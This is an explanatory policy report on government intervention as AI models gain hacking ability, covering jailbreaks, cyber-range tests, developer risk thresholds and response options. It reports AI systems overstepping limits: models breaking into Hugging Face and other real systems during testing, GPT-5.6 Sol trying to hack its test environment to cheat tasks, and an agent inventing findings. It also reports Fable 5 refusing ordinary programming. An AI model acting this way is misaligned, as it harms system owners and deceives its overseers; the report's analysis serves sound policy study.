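# When governments should intervene as AI models gain dangerous cyber capabilities

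## Frontier models, cyberattacks and the choice governments face

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable available at the time. The leading ones come from a handful of companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in the United States and Moonshot AI in China. People use them to answer questions and to write text and, increasingly, software. During 2026 the best of them also became very good at breaking into computers. They can find unnoticed flaws in widely used programs and turn them into working attacks with little or no human help. Governments have had to decide whether to watch such models, prepare for the attacks, or restrict who may use them. Restriction has a drawback, because a model that can attack a network can also help the network's owners defend it.

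### Flaws, exploits and intrusions

All large programs contain mistakes. Most are harmless, but some, called vulnerabilities, let an outsider do things the system's owner never meant to allow, such as reading private files or taking over the machine. An exploit is the code or sequence of actions that takes advantage of a vulnerability. Finding a vulnerability does not automatically give an attacker an exploit. Someone may know that a program crashes on odd input and still need a lot of skilled work to turn that crash into a way to take control.

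When the makers of a program learn of a vulnerability, they write a correction to the faulty code, called a patch, and send it to users. A zero-day is a vulnerability the makers do not yet know about, so no patch exists. Even after a patch is released, each machine remains vulnerable until someone installs it.

In *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic described three old flaws that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash any machine running the system just by connecting to it. Another was in FFmpeg, a video component used in many other programs, on a line of code that automated tests had hit five million times without catching the problem. In the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system that runs most of the world's servers, the model chained several vulnerabilities together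 to let someone with an ordinary account take complete control of a machine. The software's developers have since patched all three.

An exploit is usually one step in a longer attack. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes a campaign that Anthropic detected in September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Anthropic's coding agent, a model that carries out long tasks with software tools, against about thirty organisations. The campaign started with reconnaissance, which is learning what machines a target has and which of them an outsider can reach. The model then found vulnerabilities and exploited them to get in. Once inside, it harvested credentials (passwords and keys) and used lateral movement, going from the first machine to others on the same network. The last step of any intrusion is the effect, which is what the attacker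 set out to achieve. In this campaign the effect was data theft, and the model also sorted the stolen data. Other attackers encrypt files for ransom or shut down equipment.

The model did an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, and people stepped in at a few decision points. Only a small number of the intrusions succeeded. The operators had to check results by hand because the model overstated its findings and invented some. Woodward and Rogoyski add that the campaigns observed so far relied on familiar weaknesses such as missing patches and default passwords, and conclude that AI does not yet give attackers access to systems with sound basic security. That conclusion fits poorly with an incident they also describe from July 2026, in which OpenAI's models found a previously unknown vulnerability while breaking into another company's systems.

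### How people reach a model

A model consists of billions of numbers, called parameters or weights, that are set during training. Anyone who has the weights and enough computing power can run the model, so how a government can control it depends on where the weights are.

Most users of frontier models don't run the models themselves. They send requests to servers run by the developer or a cloud company. The developer can block some requests, close an account or switch the whole model off, so a government with authority over the developer can restrict every user's access through one company. This works quickly but can affect more people than intended. In June 2026, a US order barred foreign nationals from using two of Anthropic's models. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone, as it explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

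Few governments have that kind of authority. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, roughly 90 per cent of the computing power behind frontier models, for both training and everyday use, is under US or Chinese control. Other governments can regulate what foreign developers sell within their borders, but they cannot keep a model running if the US or Chinese government wants it withdrawn.

Under a vetted-access programme, the developer keeps the weights, and only approved people or organisations may use the model. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to eleven partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than forty other organisations that build or maintain critical software. OpenAI offered GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model less capable than Mythos Preview at finding flaws, to thousands of vetted defenders, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's Mythos is moving between governments faster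 than regulators can agree*.

A government can try to influence which organisations get access to a restricted model. In late April the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to expand access to Mythos Preview from roughly 50 organisations to 120. An official cited the risk of misuse and a shortage of computing power that might have degraded the government's own access. But restrictions depend on how well access is checked. The Next Web also reported that a small group from a private online forum gained access to the model without permission on the day Anthropic announced it.

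The developer of an open-weight model publishes the parameters for anyone to download. Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, on 16 July 2026 and scheduled the full weights for release by 27 July. Only people who can buy or rent a lot of expensive hardware can run a model that size. After publication, the developer cannot monitor or shut down copies on other people's machines. The best chance to control the model is therefore before publication, when the government with authority over the developer can act. Afterwards, governments can mostly just strengthen defences and prosecute people who misuse the model.

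Developers can release the same weights in more than one form. On 9 June Anthropic released one underlying model as Claude Fable 5, with strong safeguards, for the public, and as Claude Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, for a small number of trusted partners. A rule about "a model" therefore has to specify whether it covers the weights or the product around them. It also has to deal with the period before release, when the July incident happened. During that period the developer's own staff run the model, sometimes with its protections turned down.

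### Safeguards and jailbreaks

Safeguards are the refusals, filters, monitoring and user checks that limit what a model will do for its users. Anthropic describes several layers of them for Fable 5. Training teaches the model to decline dangerous requests. Classifiers, which are smaller AI systems, check requests and answers during a conversation and block those that look harmful. Other tools search past use for patterns of misuse. Each layer sometimes fails, so the company relies on an attacker having to get past all of them.

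Ambiguous requests are the hardest for a classifier to handle. A request to build a chain of exploits is plainly dangerous, but a request to find the vulnerabilities in a program could come from a thief or from the program's author. For Fable 5, Anthropic chose to block ambiguous requests as well, along with a wide safety margin of requests that were probably harmless. As a result, programmers doing ordinary work had requests refused. Anthropic has partly eased this problem since October by offering qualifying security professionals three tiers of vetted access with less blocking.

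A jailbreak is a way of getting a model past its safeguards, often by wording a request strangely. A narrow jailbreak unlocks a few tasks and may give an attacker nothing that a weaker model would not. A universal jailbreak unlocks most of what the safeguards block, which brings the public version close to the unrestricted one. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that perfect resistance does not appear possible today for any developer, and that someone will probably find universal jailbreaks in the future. Anthropic had an interest in saying this because it believed that a reported jailbreak had prompted the directive.

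These protections are much weaker for open-weight models, because whoever runs one can leave out the classifiers and monitoring, and can retrain the model until it stops refusing.

### One skill for attack and defence

Governments control nuclear weapons partly by controlling uranium, but cyber capability has no comparable ingredient. Anthropic attributes Mythos Preview's hacking ability to its strength in coding and reasoning. This is plausible because hacking, like debugging, involves reading code closely and working out what it will do with input its author never expected. A developer that trains a model to program better should therefore expect it to become better at hacking too, even if that isn't the goal. A government that takes such a model off the market also removes access to its other uses.

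Attackers and defenders also ask models for the same things, and the text of a request rarely proves who owns the target system. Companies routinely pay security testers to break into their networks, and the operators of the 2025 espionage campaign exploited this by telling the model that their attack was defensive testing.

In *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Congressional Research Service compared frontier models with the sensors, lasers and avionics already covered by the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement among states on exports of arms and of goods with both civilian and military uses. The comparison is limited because a laser exporter can check the buyer before shipping, while the developer of a hosted model has to judge each request as it arrives. The same customer may send a harmless request and a harmful one within a minute.

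Whether attackers or defenders gain more depends heavily on timing. Software makers can use a model to check their code for flaws before they release it, when outsiders have not yet seen it. Defenders have more to do once software is in use, because they must find the flaw, write a patch and get it installed everywhere, while an attacker needs only one unpatched machine.

### The Five Eyes warning

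On 22 June 2026, the cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes intelligence partnership (the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) jointly warned about that race. In *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026), published by the NSA, six agency leaders wrote that frontier models would exceed the industry's expectations and transform both attack and defence, and that "the timeline is not years, it is months." They also wrote that AI was shortening the time between the discovery of a vulnerability and its exploitation, which had made slow patching more dangerous.

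They advised business leaders to disconnect systems that don't need to be online, patch faster, deal with software that its makers no longer support, tighten control over who can log in, and rehearse for a breach. They said that only the urgency of this advice was new. They also urged defenders to use AI, but did not propose restricting any model.

The agencies did not explain the basis for their timeline, and CyberScoop's *Five Eyes alliance say advanced AI hacking models months away* noted that they cited no specific secret or classified sources for it. They were also vague about what would happen within those months. CyberScoop understood them to mean that hacking ability like Fable 5's would become broadly available within the year, despite the companies' efforts to hold it back. Computer Weekly's *AI-powered cyber attacks may be just months away, warn Five Eyes* took them to mean that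 the attacks themselves were still to come, although the agencies had written that adversaries were already using AI. While the warning is good evidence of what senior officials believed in June 2026, it gives rather weak support for any particular date.

### The events of 2026

- 7 April: Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, withheld it from general release and gave selected organisations access for defensive work.
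- 5 May: Google, Microsoft and xAI had agreed to let the US Commerce Department evaluate new models before release, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026).
- 2 June: President Donald Trump signed the order that the Federal Register published as *Executive Order 14409* (2026), which provides for voluntary government review of the models most capable in cyber operations.
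- 12 to 30 June: Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 under US export controls.
- 22 June: the Five Eyes agencies issued their warning.
- 21 July: OpenAI disclosed that its technology had caused a breach at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others to share, as reported in Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).
- Early August: the White House finished its framework for reviewing models and companies agreed to it, but the administration did not plan to publish it, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026).
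- 1 September: OpenAI, in *Path to Astra* (2026), rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, the first model it had placed at that level. It released the model two days later.
- 29 September: the White House presented an executive order on "super intelligence" and an accord with industry, as reported by Robles (2026), in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*.
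- 16 October: a new federal Super Intelligence Force was starting work and had told AI companies to report incidents, according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*.
- Early December: Congress had three bills or drafts before it that would let the government block dangerous models, by the count of Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*.

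### Two questions

Governments can respond passively or actively to models with dangerous cyber capabilities. Passive responses, such as the Five Eyes advice, gather information about models or prepare for harm, and leave developers free to release what they choose. Active responses, such as the June suspension, change who may use a model, when, or on what conditions. A passive response leaves a dangerous model within attackers' reach, but restricting the model can also take it away from people who use it to patch flaws. Governments need a way to judge how much danger, and what evidence of it, justifies moving from passive to active measures.

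A government could decide in advance when to intervene by writing a trigger, which joins a threshold (such as a certain score on a certain test) to an action that must follow. Or it could leave each case to an official's discretion. A person may believe that governments should sometimes restrict a model and still doubt that anyone can specify the conditions beforehand, when models change every few months. In June Anthropic complained that governments had no agreed standard for when to act on a jailbreak. The executive order of the same month relies on a threshold to determine which models are "covered frontier models", but Axios reported in *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) that the threshold is classified.

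## What makes a cyber capability dangerous

People who call a model dangerous often mean different things. Some mean that it broke into a test network. Others mean that it would let a certain kind of attacker do more damage than before, that the public can get harmful help from it, or that criminals are already using it. A model can be alarming in one of these ways but not the others, so a threshold for intervention that measures only one will sometimes flag the wrong model.

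### Capability, uplift, safeguards and harm

Capability is what a model can do when testers give it tools, time and a goal, and turn off the protections that would make it refuse. Uplift is how much more harm an attacker can do with the model than with the tools already available, so it depends on who the attacker is and what else they can get. Safeguards limit how much of the capability reaches users. Harm is the damage that attacks have done. Expected harm is a forecast of future damage, and it depends on guesses about how many people will attack and what they will target.

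Safeguards can make a very capable model nearly useless for a particular task. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model, the default version completed 2.4 per cent of tasks that called for a proof-of-concept exploit, a demonstration that a flaw can be used. The same model completed 92 per cent with Daybreak Blue, the more permissive access that OpenAI gives vetted defenders. OpenAI designed these tasks to check whether safeguards get in the way of legitimate security work, so they don't show how a determined attacker would fare. In OpenAI's separate jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests, against 59 per cent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

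A high score doesn't necessarily mean much uplift, because uplift depends on which models someone already has. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon after Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. On expert-level tasks, GPT-5.5 succeeded 71.4 per cent of the time and Mythos Preview 68.6 per cent, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. Someone who already had GPT-5.5 without its safeguards would have gained almost nothing on such tasks from also getting Mythos Preview, while someone with only the models from a year earlier would have gained a lot.

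Capability can also rise well before harm does. Software makers issued patches at record rates over the summer of 2026, but nobody had observed a comparable rise in attacks by late September (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). In early November, experts had still not seen a corresponding rise in exploitation (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Restricted access and fast patching may have helped limit attacks. Attackers may also have needed more time or hidden their successes.

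Later that month, evidence emerged of harm from much more ordinary tools. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK's cyber defence agency, said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Attackers were combining security-testing software with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). None of the weaknesses they exploited were new, and the agency said the tools gave a typical attacker no new capability. But the tools made attackers faster and more persistent, and let them work on a larger scale at lower cost. A test of whether a model can discover zero-days would not detect this form of uplift.

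### The UK's tests on simulated networks

AISI's main tests of cyber capability include capture-the-flag tasks, in which the model has to break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text, the flag. These tasks mostly test one skill at a time, such as working out what a program does without its source code. AISI has 95 of them at four levels of difficulty, according to The Decoder. No model could complete an expert-level task before April 2025. A year later, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* put that model's success rate at 73 per cent. A later comparison put it at 68.6 per cent, with GPT-5.5 less than three points ahead. That lead is too small to mean much, since Mythos Preview's own score differed by about four points between the two reports.

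A real intrusion requires an attacker to combine many such skills, and AISI tests whether models can do this on simulated networks called cyber ranges. One range, The Last Ones, represents a small company network of about 20 machines. The attacker begins inside the network without any passwords and must complete 32 steps, from reconnaissance to control of the whole network. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all 32 steps, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps per attempt, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

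GPT-5.5 completed the first range in two of ten attempts when AISI first reported on it, and in three of ten by the time AISI published *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. By then AISI had also tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which succeeded in six of ten attempts. The newer version also completed a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates industrial equipment and which the earlier version had failed to complete. Both versions had the same product name, so a rule that relied on the April test would have been using an out-of-date measurement within weeks.

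A model's performance also depends on how much computing it can use. AISI allowed each attempt up to 100 million tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write, and performance was still improving at that limit. A model that fails within this limit might succeed with a higher one, so a failure in these tests is weaker evidence than a success.

AISI concluded from the April results only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company systems once someone had given it access to the network. The test ranges had no active defenders or defensive tools, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended network, and it set out to build harder ranges.

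### Zero Energy

The hardest of these ranges is Zero Energy. AISI built it with the security firm SpecterOps over five months, following many standard defensive practices, and the NCSC reviewed the design. The builders of earlier ranges planted a weak path for the model to find, but Zero Energy has no planted path. According to *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the aim was to test whether a model could discover and exploit a path without one being planted for it.

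AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both Astra models solved the test in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. According to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026), GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, with medians of 42.6 hours and $429. The fastest run, by GPT-6.2 Astra, took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its ranges before.

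Three conditions made the task easier than a real attack. AISI turned off the models' cyber safeguards, and no security team was watching the network. A mistake in the setup also gave the models more access at the start than AISI intended. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that the result therefore does not show that a member of the public could use the released model to break into a real company's network.

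The result is still strong evidence of capability. Nobody had planted a path for the models to find, so they could not succeed just by recognising the solution to a puzzle, as they might have on the older ranges. The cost is also low enough that an attacker with an unrestricted copy of a model could afford to try attacking many companies.

The biggest gap in the tests is the lack of defenders. In a well-run company, monitoring software flags unusual logins, and staff can then disconnect the affected machine and change the stolen passwords, which may force the attacker to start again. An attack lasting 15 hours gives a watchful team a long time to notice it, though the fastest run would fit into a single night. Avoiding notice is a separate skill, and GPT-6 Astra was not much better at it than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation by a security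 company, put its success on evasion tasks at 52 per cent, against 51 per cent for Sol. The score on vulnerability research and exploitation rose from 85 to 100 per cent.

The twelve successes also come from only one network. They show that the model is reliable there, but companies differ in their software, network layout and mistakes. An unrestricted GPT-6.2 Astra could probably take over many company networks that follow good practice but aren't closely monitored. We don't yet know how it would do against a bank with a round-the-clock security team.

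### How developers define a dangerous level

Several developers have published policies that describe the level of cyber capability at which they must take extra precautions. These include OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (revised in September 2025), Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework (published in February 2025) and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. The table summarizes these four policies, using the 2025 version of Anthropic's.

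| Developer and level | A model reaches the level if it can | What the level turns on |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | remove bottlenecks to larger cyber operations, by automating attacks on reasonably hardened targets or by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws | capability, with some uplift |
| OpenAI, Critical | develop working zero-day exploits of all severity levels in many hardened critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets from a general goal | capability |
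| Google DeepMind, cyber uplift level 1 | give enough help with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale | uplift and expected harm |
| Amazon, critical threshold | enable a "moderately skilled actor" to discover valuable new flaws and automate their exploitation, beyond what public tools allow | uplift for one kind of attacker |
| Anthropic, 2025 policy | greatly enhance or automate sophisticated, destructive attacks (listed for investigation, with no fixed level) | capability and uplift |

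A system is "hardened" when someone has added protections and removed easy ways in. Particle News summarised OpenAI's High level as the ability to produce working zero-day exploits or help with stealthy intrusions into companies. That sounds close to Critical, which differs mostly in how well protected the targets are, how many the model can break, and how little human help it needs.

OpenAI's Critical level is the easiest of these to test, because testers can give the model a target and see what happens, without having to know who will use the model. But the words "many" and "hardened" leave a lot to judgement. The level also doesn't depend on what else is available, so a model could qualify even if anyone could download an equally capable one.

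Amazon's definition describes the attacker as someone with roughly an undergraduate's understanding of offensive security, and it compares the model with public research and tools. The natural test would give similar people the same task, some with the model and some without. That is slower and more expensive than running the model alone. The result also goes out of date when public tools improve, so a new model could be more capable than last year's and still fall below the threshold.

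Google DeepMind's wording comes closest to what governments care about, which is damage to people and institutions. It is also the hardest to apply, because assessors have to estimate how many attackers would use the model, what they would attack and how well the targets would defend themselves. Two careful assessors could disagree about whether a model had reached the level, even with the same test results.

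A definition based on capability can still be part of a broader assessment. OpenAI rates capability first and then considers three disaster scenarios: an exploit that spreads by itself through widely used software, disruption of industrial equipment or other critical infrastructure, and an intrusion into the financial system that costs billions of dollars. For each, it assesses how far the model would reduce the expertise, time, money and effort an attacker needs. OpenAI uses this assessment of uplift to design safeguards. A Critical rating alone doesn't prevent release, and the company released Astra after deciding that the safeguards were good enough.

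### Why OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra Critical

On 7 August 2026 OpenAI said it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, which was still in development. Earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, had been at the High level. By September OpenAI had decided that Astra met the definition of Critical. A model needs to meet only one of the two Critical conditions, and most of the evidence in Astra's system card concerns zero-day exploits.

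The most direct evidence comes from two long experiments on real, widely used software. OpenAI gave Astra a goal, source code and standard research tools, and let it run up to 64 copies of itself as helpers. Human experts watched for safety and checked the results but could not suggest ideas. In one experiment, Astra took 29 hours to find several unknown flaws in a web browser and combine them into an attack that escaped the sandbox, the barrier that keeps a web page's code away from the rest of the computer. The experts then realised that the version they had supplied lacked some of the public version's protections, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack to the official release. It succeeded after another 12 hours.

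The other target was the kernel of a hardened operating system. Within 12 hours, Astra had found several previously unknown flaws and used one to gain full control of the machine from an ordinary account. OpenAI has not named either product because some users may not have installed the patches yet.

The benchmark scores need careful interpretation because a model may have learned about the tested flaws in training. ExploitBench gives a model 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from web pages, and measures how far it can turn each into an exploit. Astra scored 100 per cent, but OpenAI suspected that it had learned about some of the flaws in training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given and instead exploited a different published flaw that it recalled. OpenAI then built a version with 20 flaws disclosed after the model's knowledge cutoff.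 Astra scored 39.0 per cent on this version, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a post on a company blog. It also discovered two zero-days during the test. On ExploitGym, which requires a model to turn known flaws into full control of a target, Astra scored 42.4 per cent, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*.

Irregular, an outside tester, gave Astra 226 challenges involving real software and hardware. Astra solved 86, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Its successes included zero-day attacks on browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases. But Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Irregular concluded that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems.

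OpenAI and Irregular may use "hardened" differently, which could explain why Irregular's finding seems to conflict with the rating, since both Critical conditions mention hardened targets. OpenAI called its browser and operating system hardened, while Irregular wrote of "fully hardened" targets. The evidence shows that Astra can break some well-protected products without human help. To judge whether it can break "many", OpenAI relied on two detailed experiments and a range of weaker evidence. OpenAI's caution was reasonable, because failures in a test don't rule out success with more time or better tools. In December, AISI said its Zero Energy results supported the rating for both Astra models, but those results mainly concern the other condition, carrying out a whole attack from a general goal.

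The rating doesn't measure how likely a model is to attack something its user never asked it to attack. OpenAI tested this by giving models very hard hacking tasks that they could cheat on by breaking into the surrounding systems. With its safeguards off, GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56 per cent of the tests, while Astra, though more capable, never did. An accident of this kind doesn't require exceptional skill. Over the summer, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security evaluations, and Martin reports that most got in by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords.

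### Two hard cases

A model that is excellent at finding flaws but cannot exploit any of them would not reach OpenAI's Critical level or meet Amazon's definition, which requires exploitation as well as discovery. Excluding it seems right if the user is a novice, who could do little with a list of flaws. But a state agency with its own exploit writers might gain a great deal from the model if finding flaws is what slows the agency down. The same model could therefore qualify under Google DeepMind's definition because of who might use it.

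An attacker could also take the list of flaws to a second model that is better at building exploits, which is one reason to be wary of judging models separately. OpenAI's safeguards already go further than its definition. Outside its vetted-access programme, the company restricts large-scale automated searches for flaws and the building of exploit chains. But defenders can patch many flaws without an exploit, so a model like this might well help them more than it helps attackers.

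Now suppose a model helps novices a great deal and experts not at all. It might guide a beginner through known attacks on unpatched machines, which an expert can already do. It would fall short of Critical, because it produces nothing new and cannot break hardened targets. It would fall short of Amazon's threshold too, since it finds no new flaws. Whether it is dangerous depends on numbers that none of the tests above supply. A rough estimate of the extra harm is:

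*extra harm = number of attackers × attempts by each × increase in the chance of success × damage per success*

A single capability score cannot show which of two models is more dangerous, because the expected harm also depends on how many attackers each model helps and how much damage each attack does. In an invented example, 10,000 novices each make one attempt, and the first model raises their chance of success from 1 to 6 per cent. That gives 500 extra successful attacks, which at $50,000 of damage each makes $25 million of extra harm. The second model helps a single expert group, raising its chance of causing a $2 billion disaster from 10 to 20 per cent. The expected extra harm is $200 million, eight times as much. With 200,000 novices instead of 10,000, the first model would be worse, at $500 million.

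The attacks that the NCSC described in November look more like the novice case than the expert one. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the agency expected AI to make hostile actors faster and more efficient without fundamentally changing their goals. A government that intervened only when a model could break hardened systems would have had no reason to act on the tools behind those attacks. A threshold low enough to include those tools would also cover many models that people use for ordinary programming.

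## What passive and active responses consist of

Governments have many possible responses besides watching and banning, and the right threshold for acting depends on the response. The threshold can be low for issuing a warning, because a mistaken warning does little damage, but it needs to be much higher for taking a model away from people who use it for ordinary programming.

### Where the line falls

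Passive responses leave developers free to release what they choose, while active responses restrict that freedom. Suppose a developer plans to release a model to the public next Monday with safeguards it chose itself. A government measure is passive if the developer can comply with it and still release the model as planned.

By this test, whether a response is compulsory doesn't determine whether it is active. A law requiring companies to report every serious incident would be passive, because the Monday release would still happen. An official who persuades a company to hold a model back is responding actively, because this changes who can use the model, even though no order was issued. The White House was pushing in that direction in April when it opposed wider access to Mythos Preview.

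Small details can change a measure from passive to active. Testing a model before release is passive if the developer may release it at any time, whatever the testers find. If the developer has to wait for the testers, the measure includes a delay. In *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, supported the 30-day pre-release review outlined in Executive Order 14409. That review would not delay a release if the developer would have spent those 30 days on its own final tests anyway.

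Prosecuting a hacker is a passive response, even if it leads to prison, because the model stays on sale. Giving defenders early access to a model is an active response if the government decides who gets it first, because everyone else has to wait. A company can also choose to stagger access itself. On 22 June, OpenAI released a more permissive version of GPT-5.5-Cyber only to vetted security companies and researchers, according to Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026).

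### The range of responses

The table lists nine responses, roughly from the least to the most intrusive.

| Response | What it changes | What the government must know first | How easily it is undone | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watch public evidence | Nothing for developers or users | Which sources to trust | At once | Government analysts |
| Require reports | Developers must disclose test results or incidents | What to ask for, and from whom | Easily, though nobody can take back a leaked secret | Developers |
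| Test models before release | Officials learn what a model can do | Which models to test, and how | Easily | Government, for staff and computing; developers, if they must wait |
| Warn and harden likely targets | Attacks succeed less often or do less damage | Which systems matter and how exposed they are | Rarely needs undoing, but the money is gone | Owners of the systems, taxpayers, sometimes AI companies |
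| Prosecute misuse | Attackers face punishment | Who did it, with proof that satisfies a court | Slowly, once a court has convicted | Police and courts; victims have already suffered the harm |
| Choose who gets early access | Some users get a model before others | Who needs it most, and who will keep it safe | Easy to widen, hard to narrow | Organisations left off the list |
| Delay release | Nobody outside the developer gets the model yet | That the model is dangerous and that the time will be useful | In a day, but nobody gets the lost time back | The developer and its would-be users |
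| Withdraw a released model | Current users lose it | What the model adds to the alternatives, and whether copies exist | Quickly for a hosted model; withdrawal barely works for an open-weight one | Current users, including defenders, and the developer |
| Act against foreign developers or operators | People beyond the reach of domestic law face costs or lose a market | Who is responsible, and how their government will react | Sanctions quickly, damaged relations slowly | Exporters, domestic users, possibly allies |

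Responses in the last row can be active or passive. Banning a foreign developer's model from the domestic market is active, while disrupting a foreign gang's servers is passive because it doesn't restrict the model.

Responses further down the table aren't always harder to reverse. A government can lift a delay more easily than it can overturn a conviction, but inaction can be harder to reverse than either, because nobody can recall an open-weight model after its developer publishes it.

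The cost also falls on different people. Developers and their customers pay for most active responses. Taxpayers and the owners of water plants, hospitals and small businesses pay for most hardening, though they didn't build the model. A government may therefore find it politically easier to restrict one company, or to do neither, than to make thousands of organisations replace old equipment.

### Gathering information and arranging early access

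Watching public evidence takes few resources, but officials see only what others happen to publish. In October the UK government said it would look at how to identify and report serious AI incidents and near misses. It plans to consider this alongside its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), but had not settled the details. The same package included work on responding to incidents involving AI agents, which officials think could spread faster and more widely than the emergencies governments usually plan for.

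A company can't report an incident it hasn't noticed. McKinney and Python (2026) looked at the recent cases in which models under test broke into other organisations' systems. *EFF's AI Cybersecurity Policy Framework*, their paper for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, found that developers didn't notice most of the incidents until long afterwards because they monitored their tests poorly. A government that wants timely reports may therefore also have to require monitoring. That would still be a passive response, since it governs how a company runs its tests and doesn't restrict the model's release.

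Governments need experts to test models. Germany launched an AI security institute on 8 June, according to Grimm's *Getting frontier access*. Grimm presents the UK's institute as a template and argues that pay, a clear mission and fast hiring matter most in attracting experts. European governments also depend on foreign companies for the models themselves. In *When AI Agents Attack*, Csernatoni and Pawlak (2026) want the European Union to reduce that dependence, monitor attacks by AI agents in real time and invest in AI defences.

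Early access has been messier than the table suggests. Axios' *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product* (2026) reported that in April OpenAI was briefing members of the Five Eyes partnership so they could go through vetting and sign up for its cyber model. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which complicated the rollout of its Mythos Preview model, while the National Security Agency was testing the same model.

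Officials also have to decide how many organisations to put on the list. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age*, published in April 2026, proposed widening defenders' access to such models. TechInformed's *OpenAI expands cyber AI access for vetted defenders* describes a tiered system that gives better-vetted users more permissive models and would extend to local governments and smaller infrastructure providers. A longer list reaches more of the organisations that attackers are likely to target, but it also gives attackers more accounts to steal.

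### Hardening

The word "passive" doesn't describe hardening well, because a government can spend heavily on it and issue binding orders without restricting any model. For example, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, Executive Order 14409 requires the US cyber defence agency, CISA, to speed up the defence of civilian federal systems by issuing binding directives, which apply to federal agencies and not to AI developers.

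Hardening also protects against models that the government cannot restrict, because it makes attacks less likely to succeed, or less damaging, whichever model the attacker used. Restricting a model reduces only the help that attackers get from that model. In the earlier example of 10,000 novices, a model raised their success rate from 1 to 6 per cent. If better patching halved both rates, the extra successes would fall from 500 to 250 and the extra harm from $25 million to $12.5 million. Patching would also prevent 50 of the 100 attacks that would have succeeded without the model.

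For a small country this may be the only strong response available. Raieste, Grünberg and colleagues (2026), in *National Cyber Resilience in the Age of AI*, set out a doctrine for Estonia, which has faced repeated campaigns from a much larger adversary since 2007. They would first decide which state functions must not fail, then harden the systems that others rely on for trust and enforce minimum security standards elsewhere. The remaining policies are to automate defence within the law, mobilise the whole country, and promptly tell the public what has happened. Raieste and colleagues don't expect to stop every attack, but they want to ensure that no single incident is decisive, partly because many campaigns against democracies aim to make a government look incompetent.

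A government can also use the dangerous models to harden systems. In two British pilots, frontier models helped find and fix more than a thousand potential vulnerabilities in government systems, according to the Cabinet Office. This work is useful, but the figure doesn't show how many of the flaws an attacker could have used or how many remain.

Warnings are the least expensive part of hardening. In December, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) issued another, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, addressed to all organisations. Warnings help only organisations with the staff and money to act on them.

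### The US vulnerability clearinghouse

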